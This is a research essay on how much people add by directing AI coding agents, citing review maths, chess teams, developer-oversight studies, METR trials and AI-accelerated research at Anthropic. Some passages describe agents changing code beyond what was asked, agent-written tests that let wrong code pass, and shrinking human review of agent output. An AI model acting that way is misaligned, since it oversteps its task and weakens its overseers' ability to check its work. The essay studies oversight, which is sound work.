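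Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors. Adding a human reviewer would help only if people find errors that the models miss, and none of these experiments included human reviewers. The strongest reason to expect a person to catch different errors is that they may know something the models don't, such as why the shop stopped sending invoices at night, but that advantage disappears once somebody writes the information down for the agents.

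Companies can also rely on tests instead of reviewers of either kind. Luu worked until 2013 for a processor company that did not review code by default. About a thousand machines constantly generated and ran tests for roughly twenty designers and twenty test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. In Luu's experience, software companies that rely on review do far worse, so he is comfortable shipping agents' code that nobody has read.

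Half of those engineers worked on testing, though, and current models design tests badly unless a person directs them. Luu saw the same need when he had agents manage the development of a strong board game program. Both GPT and Claude Opus models produced worthless work unsupervised but made progress when he directed them, with the GPT models needing less prodding. This evidence suggests that people can stop checking individual changes before they can stop deciding how the whole system gets checked.

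### How long a gap has to last

An engineer who learns to make up for a model's weakness recovers the time spent learning only if the weakness lasts long enough. If the engineer spends 40 hours learning how to stop agents from duplicating code, and this saves two hours a week, the engineer breaks even after 20 weeks. If a new model fixes the weakness after three months, the engineer has lost 14 hours.

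The investment is riskier because people find it hard to tell which techniques work. Luu tested "caveman mode", a popular instruction that makes an agent write as briefly as possible. After two runs of one task, it seemed to cut the average cost by about 70%, from $40.38 to $12.45. After fifty runs, the saving was only about a quarter, from $24.21 to $17.97. The results were probably slightly better with the instruction on that task and worse on two others, and the pattern changed again with other models.

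A reasonable reply is that the most useful knowledge is about the business rather than about models. An engineer who knows how a company's invoices work and why customers complain about them can use that knowledge with any model, and would have learned much of it on the job anyway. Tricks for handling one model's habits are less worth learning. Goedecke's other recommendation, clear technical writing, also doesn't depend on a particular model, though it would lose value if AI companies found a good way to train for it.

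### The speed limit from work left to people

The work that people still do at their old pace limits how much AI can speed up a project, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If that work took a fraction *h* of the original time and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast.

Suppose people must still do 20 hours of the work on a 100-hour project. If agents do the other 80 hours' worth ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, or 3.6 times faster. If they do it a hundred times faster, it takes 20.8 hours, or 4.8 times faster. The project can never go more than five times faster, because the 20 hours of human work remain. Running many projects at once lets the agents work on something else while they wait, but it doesn't remove the limit, because each project still takes 20 hours of somebody's time.

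Human work becomes more valuable when it is the bottleneck. Once agents are a hundred times faster, cutting an hour from the 80 hours their part originally took shortens the project by 36 seconds, while cutting an hour from the human part shortens it by an hour. A company should then pay well for people who can do the human part quickly.

It should also pay well for a way to do without them. Making the agents ten times faster again would save 43 minutes. Giving the agents half of the human work would save almost ten hours, cutting the project from 20.8 hours to 10.9. The gaps that are most profitable for people to fill are therefore also the most profitable for AI companies to close, so high pay for filling a gap doesn't show that the gap will last. AI companies may not be able to close it, though. A model that learns on the job would have been worth a great deal in 2026, but nobody had solved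 the problem.

### Chess teams

Chess players have worked with programs stronger than themselves for much longer than programmers have. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played the first game of "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team, according to *How To Become A Centaur*. Between 2005 and 2008, eight large "freestyle" tournaments let players use computers without restriction.

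These teams are a popular example of people adding value to a superior machine, but the evidence that they outplayed engines is mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis on a University at Buffalo website, compares 850 performances in those tournaments with about as many by engines alone in the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's top move, but they did not quite reach parity on the average size of their errors. Some of the engines also had slower time controls, which may have helped them.

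Individual games show more clearly what a person could add. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a position for which a specialist book covered only castling. Engines of the time rated that line highly because it won a pawn, but it led to an endgame that the opponent could hold with a blockade. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He won by finding a gap in the engines' analysis and working around it, which is how people add value in the steering argument.

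The new neural-network engines closed that gap. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses. In one game of his final, Edwards followed a four-step plan that he thought extended further ahead than the engines could see. It took him 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules, and the game was drawn.

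A user in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the next final. In another elite event, the same user counted 136 draws and one decisive game. A blunder that was not among the engine's five best moves decided that game. If a person chose that move over the engine's advice, they wrongly overruled the engine and lost the game as a result.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because the person would soon be a liability. In correspondence chess the useful period was longer, since Edwards was still beating strong opponents with his own research in 2017, almost two decades after Kasparov's first game. But it did end. A commenter objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything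 people do. Gwern answered that the people who had promoted chess teams as a model for other work should not have generalised either.

That answer is fair to the promoters, but it doesn't show that the same will happen in software. Accurate play in chess usually leads to a draw, so a better team may have no room to prove it, whereas a program can nearly always be made faster or more useful. Every chess game also ends with a result that a computer can check, which makes chess ideal for training, but large parts of software engineering produce no such result. The chess record is still evidence against the idea that people will always be able to spot what a machine overlooks in work that a machine can score.

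### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have compared people, AI and combinations of the two on many tasks besides chess. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments, most of which used AI other than language models. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI, but made the results worse when the AI was better.

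The condition for useful code review explains how this can happen. Suppose a person corrects 40% of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person raises this to 75%. If it is right 90% of the time, the same person lowers it to 85%. The person is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

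Those experiments are old by the standards of AI, so the team repeated the analysis with generative AI only. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results also included AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the figures may contain errors.

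The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. If a person and an AI are about equally good, picking whichever scored higher in an experiment favours the one that was lucky. This could explain part of the combination's shortfall when the two are close, but not large losses when the AI is far ahead.

Few of these experiments resemble an engineer correcting an agent in a codebase the engineer has known for years. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that coding benchmarks leave out problems that need both a person's reasoning and an AI's speed, and they built a benchmark to measure what the person adds. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though they caution that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The finding fits a narrower version of the steering argument,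 in which a person takes over the part the model does badly and leaves the rest alone. A person who second-guesses everything a stronger model does is likely to make the result worse.

### Making up for weaknesses and deciding what to build

The chess games and the experiments had fixed goals, so they tested only compensatory steering. The review formula also covers only compensatory steering, because it assumes everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. People might still add value by setting goals even if the five premises were false.

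Goedecke's original essay already counted ideas as part of an engineer's value over replacement. An engineer who thinks of a useful feature that nobody assigned has clear value, because a replacement would have done the assigned work but not had the idea. Paxton goes further. He divides engineering into execution, judgement about which problems are worth solving, and taste in what is good. He expects agents to take over execution completely, and would assume that AI can solve any problem that somebody can describe perfectly. He thinks judgement and taste will gain value as execution gets cheaper.

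But much of what Paxton wants to leave to people would still be compensatory. Suppose an engineer suggests adding customers' dates of birth to the shop's export. Deciding whether to do it involves a question of fact, whether the law allows it, and a prediction about whether it would help the staff sell more. A model with no gaps would handle both at least as well as the engineer. People make such decisions now partly because models are unreliable at them, and Willison's experience with games shows that models can improve at matters of taste too. Paxton himself expects AI to write more and more of the design documents, until a person can state a broad goal and accept the finished product.

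The shop's owner would still have to decide whether she wants to hold her customers' dates of birth. She might refuse even if it were legal and profitable. However skilled the model is, it can't settle this for her, because the answer depends on what she wants. A perfect model could explain the consequences and ask her good questions, so she wouldn't need to give it a complete description. She could also tell it to maximise profit and decide everything else itself, but she would still be setting a goal.

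Someone would therefore still have to set goals for a model with no gaps, although this may take very little time and the person need not be an engineer. An engineer would have value over replacement at this only by choosing better goals than the owner would with the model's help. The engineer might know the customers better or have an idea that neither the owner nor the model came up with, though such ideas would be rare with a perfect model.

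## What happens when developers direct agents

Even when the shop's owner knows what she wants, somebody has to turn her wish into a request, check what the agent produces and decide whether to accept it. Two research teams described this work in 2026. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work, most of them every day. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the models that Willison credits with making agents dependable, so they show how people directed weaker agents.

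In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with their usual agents. Each developer brought their own task, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system, and spent about 40 minutes on it while thinking aloud. Afterwards, each drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The team then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments, in which developers discussed the same kind of work.

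### Before the agent starts

Many developers keep a file of standing instructions that the harness adds to every session. It explains the project, names libraries the agent must not use and lists things it must never delete. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees called this file his most important asset, while another had hardly touched the default settings. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier surveys of 2,303 such files. Developers kept editing the files in small steps but rarely used them to state requirements such as speed or security.

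Next, the developer and the agent usually write a plan together. Agents fill gaps in a plan by guessing, or follow it too literally. One interviewee imagined asking for a program that plans a trip with a stop on the way. An agent may code exactly that route, whereas an engineer would see that the program needs a setting for the length of the stop. To prevent such mistakes, developers split the work into pieces they can test separately, and some write the few central lines of code themselves.

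Developers in the Reddit threads describe more elaborate methods. Some have the agent interview them until it has no more questions, or have one company's model write the plan and another's criticise it. Others list what the agent must not change and define in one line what counts as finished. For the shop, that line might be, "An order without a delivery date exports correctly, all invoice tests pass, and nothing outside the export module changes."

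A plan like this contains both kinds of steering. Including orders without dates in the export is a goal, while the ban on changes outside the module makes up for the agents' habit of doing more than they were asked. Because developers mix the two in the same document, the time they spend planning doesn't show how much of their work a better model would make unnecessary.

### While it runs and after it stops

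Dhanorkar's interviewees rarely watched their agents work. They gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly, and noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Interrupting an agent often did not fix the problem. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when he corrected it, so he stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

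Park and colleagues began with an older theory of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They had to change it to fit coding agents. In the older theory, the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands the machine can execute. A coding agent takes the plan itself as its command, so the first round of teaching disappears into planning. The new framework has seven stages:

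1. **Plan:** say what to build, within which limits.
2. **Monitor:** follow the agent's work as it happens.
3. **Wait:** leave it alone. Some developers started other agents in the meantime, and one watched YouTube.
4. **Review:** read the changes, run tests and try the feature.
5. **Teach:** tell the agent what to correct.
6. **Manual fix:** make the correction by hand, usually because that is quicker.
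7. **Update assets:** record the lesson for future sessions.

A task may go through several rounds of review and correction. In the first 30 threads that Park's team labelled, 366 of 1,114 relevant passages concerned review, 230 updating assets, 204 planning, and only 40 fixing code by hand. These numbers don't measure working time, because the team had selected threads with a lot of discussion of supervision.

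The last stage matters most for how long steering stays valuable. A developer who is tired of making the same correction can write it into the instruction file, but the agent may not follow it. A "hook" is more reliable. It is a small program that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, for example to run the nearest test after every edit. If the edit broke something the test covers, the agent gets the test failure before it builds on the mistake. Compensatory steering can therefore decrease even if the models stay the same.

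Neither study measured whether any of these practices produces better software. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing, for example, whether more planning reduces later correction. Their participants had also seen the older theory before drawing their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work.

### Four proposed measures

In August 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that research on coding agents had neglected these exchanges. Benchmarks reward agents for finishing tasks alone, while developers increasingly struggle to communicate with agents, check their work and trust them. The researchers propose four measures:

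- **Task alignment:** how similar the agent's understanding of the task is to what the user meant.
- **Steerability:** how closely the agent's behaviour after a correction matches the change the user intended.
- **Verifiability:** how often the user's verdict on the result agrees with the true verdict.
- **Adaptability:** how much better the agent performs after a number of sessions than it did at the start.

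About 850 of SWE-bench's tasks come from a single project, Django, but solving one has no effect on the next, so the benchmark can't reward an agent for learning the codebase.

The paper offers definitions but no measurements, and at least one definition, that of verifiability, needs revision. Suppose 95% of an agent's changes are right and the user approves them all without looking. The user's verdicts are then correct 95% of the time, so the agent gets an excellent score for verifiability even though the user checked none of the changes. A better measure would separately count how many of the bad changes the user catches.

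Wang and colleagues also argue that studying how people direct agents will remain useful even if AI takes over coding. They expect more capable agents to create more decisions, many of them personal or specific to an organisation, and people to move from writing code to specifying and evaluating it. This argument is convincing for decisions about what to build but weaker for evaluation, much of which compensates for agents' weaknesses.

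### METR's two trials

METR has made the most careful attempt to measure how much AI speeds up developers, though its famous first result is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were not useful in general, although models could by then complete tasks that take people an hour or two.

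In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that forecasters quote comes from these estimates. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the trial lost keen users of AI and also tasks that developers didn't want to do without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back such tasks. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty hours by hand.

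For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI doesn't help with seven of them but cuts the other three to one hour each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 73. If the developer submits only the seven he doesn't mind doing without AI, the trial will show no gain.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people drop out. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR therefore decided to change the design and is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone does, and trials that assign each developer to work either with or without AI on every task. The last option would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit those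 who rely on AI.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid the problem of relying on volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, the researchers regard its results as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

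Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not account for all of this increase, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. The main estimate from this method is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

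Even that figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. But these methods treat the steep rise in early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI, so they probably underestimate AI's effect. The estimates are also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

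The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased more than other work, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that agents had introduced. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which comes to roughly $19 per pull request.

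Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing until it had doubled after about nine months. This would fit people gradually learning to direct agents, but the models also improved over those months, and developers who produce more code for any reason also accumulate more use of AI. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of new models by looking for jumps in output after each release. However, a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method couldn't show how much the models contributed.

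The gain in pull requests was also about the same for junior and senior engineers. This suggests that directing agents well doesn't take long experience, though the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. Managers had the largest gain, 86%, probably because many had written little code before.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which is not statistically different from zero. This fits Goedecke's view that agents do worst where the work depends on knowing a system's history. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit the models better.

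### More code than releases

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before it becomes part of a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effect further, with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The study compared changes in the work of AI users with changes in the work of similar developers. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

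The later stages grew much less. Developers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which they take as a sign that the two strongly complement each other.

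The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value near zero means that a project needs both in nearly fixed proportions. Let *A* be the work done with AI and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, which are only for illustration, the standard formula for output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 and people do no more than before, output increases by 24%. If *A* grew without limit, output would still increase by only 26%. As under Amdahl's law, the human part limits the gain, and making code easier to produce has already brought almost all the benefit it can.

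The studies by He and by Demirer are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose the shop's programmers used to merge 20 pull requests a month and release a new version every Friday. With agents they merge 42 a month and still release every Friday. Each release now contains about twice as many changes, so the number of releases can understate what customers receive. Total use is even harder to increase, because people have limited time for apps and a good new one may draw them away from an old one. However, nobody has shown that the additional pull requests at He's company were worth having.

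Neither study isolates what the people contributed, because both compare people who use AI with people who use less of it or none. The measured gain would be the same whether a developer had steered the agent away from design mistakes or had only passed on requests. The low elasticity doesn't settle this either, because a human bottleneck can be a judgement that no model could make or a weekly release meeting. To measure the value of direction, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with direction from engineers who know the codebase, with direction from engineers who don't, and with no direction, then have independent reviewers compare the results.

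### When people stop reading

At He's company, much of the human bottleneck was in code review. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
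| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost the entire decline was in reviews with a comment, the kind most likely to reflect careful reading. If the number of pull requests tripled over the same period, people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, even though the share fell, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

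No damage had shown up by April 2026. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and AI-written pull requests were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have caught little. Or the harm may take longer to appear, since these measures do not cover outages, undetected faults or code that will be hard to change in three years.

Open-source AI projects show a milder version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations. Someone other than the submitter reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among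 contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

Dhanorkar's interviews help explain how careful people end up approving code they don't understand. Developers take longer to read an agent's code than their own, and there is more of it. Each time the agent fixes something, it may also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer has to start again. One developer who wanted to make a trivial change, such as a different font size, spent a long time finding out how the code worked because he hadn't written it.

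Developers take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. They check the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan. They treat passing tests as proof that the code is right. They skim summaries and function names for anything odd. When the agent uses a technology they don't know, they trust it, so they check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One interviewee had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, although different models often make the same errors.

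One interviewee still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code behaved when they decided how to connect their own systems to it. Some of the Reddit users stayed involved for a similar reason, and one regularly rewrote a risky function by hand "to keep the map in my head". These developers read code to find faults in the current change, but also to remain able to direct the agent later.

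### Tests instead of reading

Some teams have concluded that they can no longer read every change. inside-it.ch, a Swiss technology news site, describes Kiro Crew, an open-source project at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which three full-time developers and their agents merged 1,000 pull requests in one week. The developers had planned to read every pull request but gave up within a day. Even if all three had spent a 40-hour week only on reading, they would have had about seven minutes for each one.

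Each change now goes through automatic tests and several AI reviewers that run on different models. The pipeline combines the reviewers' findings into a single verdict, and if it is negative, the agent has to try again. The pipeline merges simple changes automatically and leaves the rest to a person. People also decide which features to build, and the whole team discusses the large ones. The developers' work has shifted from checking code to building and maintaining the pipeline, with maintenance taking about a fifth of their time. These figures come from AWS itself and don't include how many faults reached users.

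Repeated review in the pipeline can make code needlessly complex, a weakness Goedecke would recognise. One reviewer points out a rare case, the agent adds code to handle it, and the next reviewer finds a rare case in that code. After five rounds, ten lines have become a small system that nobody needs. The team therefore checks whether each suggested fix is proportionate to the problem.

Tests don't have this tendency to ask for more, but their value depends on how well a person or model designs them. Wang and colleagues note that agents now usually write the tests as well as the code. If an agent misunderstands the request, its tests may repeat the misunderstanding and let incorrect code pass. The user then has to check both the tests and the code. Luu quotes Em Chu, a compiler engineer, who calls model-written tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

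Luu's former employer, the processor company that shipped almost no serious bugs despite having no routine review, solved this by generating nearly all its tests instead of writing them by hand. About 80% of its test machines generated and ran new random tests. The other 20% reran old tests that had once found a bug, and one pass through them took three months. One or two engineers worked full time sorting the failures and fixing the generator when it raised a false alarm. Luu roughly estimates that testing took 55% of the engineers' total effort. He argues that running a thousand different tests is far more likely to find a bug than running the same test a thousand times, as many software companies do.

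A random test needs a way to check the result, since nobody has written down the expected answer. For the shop's export, a program could invent ten thousand orders, including some with no delivery date, names in Arabic or a quantity of zero. It could then check that the spreadsheet has exactly one row per order and that the rows add up to the same total as the invoices. Rules like these hold for any input. They would catch many mistakes that a reviewer would miss, but they wouldn't show whether the staff can find the column they need.

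One of Dhanorkar's interviewees thought that a team could stop looking at its code entirely if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product manager wanted. Human judgement would then be concentrated in the rules the tests enforce, which works well where the rules are short and the code is long. However, leaving something out of the tests would do more harm. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything that no test protects will quickly get worse. For example, without a test for speed or appearance, a pipeline will accept a change that makes an export slow or ugly, even though a reviewer might have noticed the problem and stopped it.

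### Half a million lines in eleven days

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, shows how far this approach can go under favourable conditions. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, translated 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer and directed about 50 workflows, each a fixed series of steps for agents to carry out.

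That is almost 49,000 lines a day. To read them all in that time, Sumner would have had to read more than 2,000 lines an hour without sleeping. At a brisk 500 lines an hour, reading the code once would take 27 working weeks. Even if he read some of it, most of the evidence that the new code worked had to come from automatic checks.

He began by setting the goal, which was to move Bun from Zig to Rust without redesigning it. In Zig, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes this causes. Whether that advantage is worth the disruption of a port depends on what one wants for Bun over the coming years, so it can't be settled by testing. The person in charge of a port must also decide how to divide the work, which failures to deal with first, and when the new version is good enough to replace the old one. A better model could take over much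 of this later decision-making, because the goal is already fixed.

An agent could use tests to decide most of the rest. Bun's tests are largely JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. The agent could translate part of the code, run the tests that depend on it, and correct the translation until they passed. Rust's compiler also checked the code before any test ran.

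A port is much easier to check than ordinary development because the old program is a complete statement of what the new one should do, including details that nobody would think to write in a request. Developers can run both versions and compare the results, even on inputs that no existing test covers. Since the old code is already divided into files and functions, many agents can work on it at once without first agreeing on a design. A port also leaves less room for Goedecke's errors of ignorance, because most of what the agent needs to know is in the code it is translating.

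Comparing the two versions' behaviour still leaves some qualities untested. If the old version has a bug, a faithful translation will have it too. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its safety checks in sections marked "unsafe", so a translation that relied heavily on such sections could pass every test and still lack much of the safety that was the reason for moving. Matching behaviour also doesn't show whether engineers will find half a million lines of new code easy to work with.

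The case is also weak evidence of how much Sumner's direction helped. He knew Bun better than almost anyone, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells coding agents. Nobody has repeated the port with an engineer new to Bun, so it is unclear whether his knowledge saved the agents months of mistakes or whether a less expert engineer could have used the tests to get nearly the same result.

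Most programming has no older version to copy. If the shop's staff want an export that is easier to use, somebody would first have to find out what "easier" means to them. Every improvement would show up as an error in a comparison with the current export.

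## People and AI in AI research

The shop's staff can try a new export and say whether they like it, but in research nobody knows at the start what the right answer looks like. A team that wants a better language model can spend days or weeks testing a hunch and still be unsure whether it was correct. People who direct models should stay valuable here if they do anywhere, because goals are vague and results are slow to check. But their value is also harder to establish, because a researcher's judgement is about as hard to grade as a model's.

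Suppose a team suspects that its model does badly on long tasks because the training data contain many near-identical documents. The project has five parts:

1. **Choosing a question:** Is this worth a month of work, compared with everything else the team could study?
2. **Designing experiments:** How large should the test models be, and which measurements would settle the matter?
3. **Engineering:** Write the code that removes the duplicates, start the training runs and fix whatever breaks.
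4. **Interpreting:** The new model scores two points higher. Did the change cause this, or was it luck?
5. **Deciding what comes next:** Repeat the experiment on a larger model, try a variant or drop the idea.

Engineering is the part of AI research most like ordinary software, and tests can check much of it. A careless agent can do more harm when interpreting results. Two identical training runs rarely give exactly the same score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a useless idea will seem to gain two points or more about 8% of the time. A team that tests 20 useless ideas can expect one or two such false successes, while agents that test 200 will produce about 16. Each may lead to an expensive larger run unless somebody doubts the result and repeats the small run first.

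### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report of 5 November, which thezvi quotes at length, describes unusually wide access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, staff surveys, and figures for computing, headcount and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

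METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The most visible support for this estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the year since October 2025 as in the two years before it.

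Some of this evidence concerns models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

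METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The pace on the index rose by 90%, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the factor in the AI Futures Project's November forecast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

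Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because making an employee faster does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

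For comparison, an outside observer estimated in *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos was announced, that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times soon afterwards. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a large improvement would leave the speedup far below 12 times.

Most relevant to the steering argument, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous work, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model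 training on its own.

### What readers can't check

In exchange for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether its findings depended on the removed material. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too.

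Readers can follow the argument from benchmark scores, but they have much less evidence about what caused the acceleration. Separating the effect of AI from that of more staff, more experiments or better training methods requires knowing how each of these changed. METR had data on most of them, but the public report contains only part of what it learned, so the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement.

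METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would hold back progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis that would show readers METR's reasons.

Even with full access, METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. According to thezvi, they had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were just confirming what they already believed. KSL reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. Outsiders who rely on the company's own publications may therefore underestimate the acceleration as well as overestimate it.

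### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published more about its agents' everyday work, though it also judges that work itself. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported on coding tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates rose between January and July. But in the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

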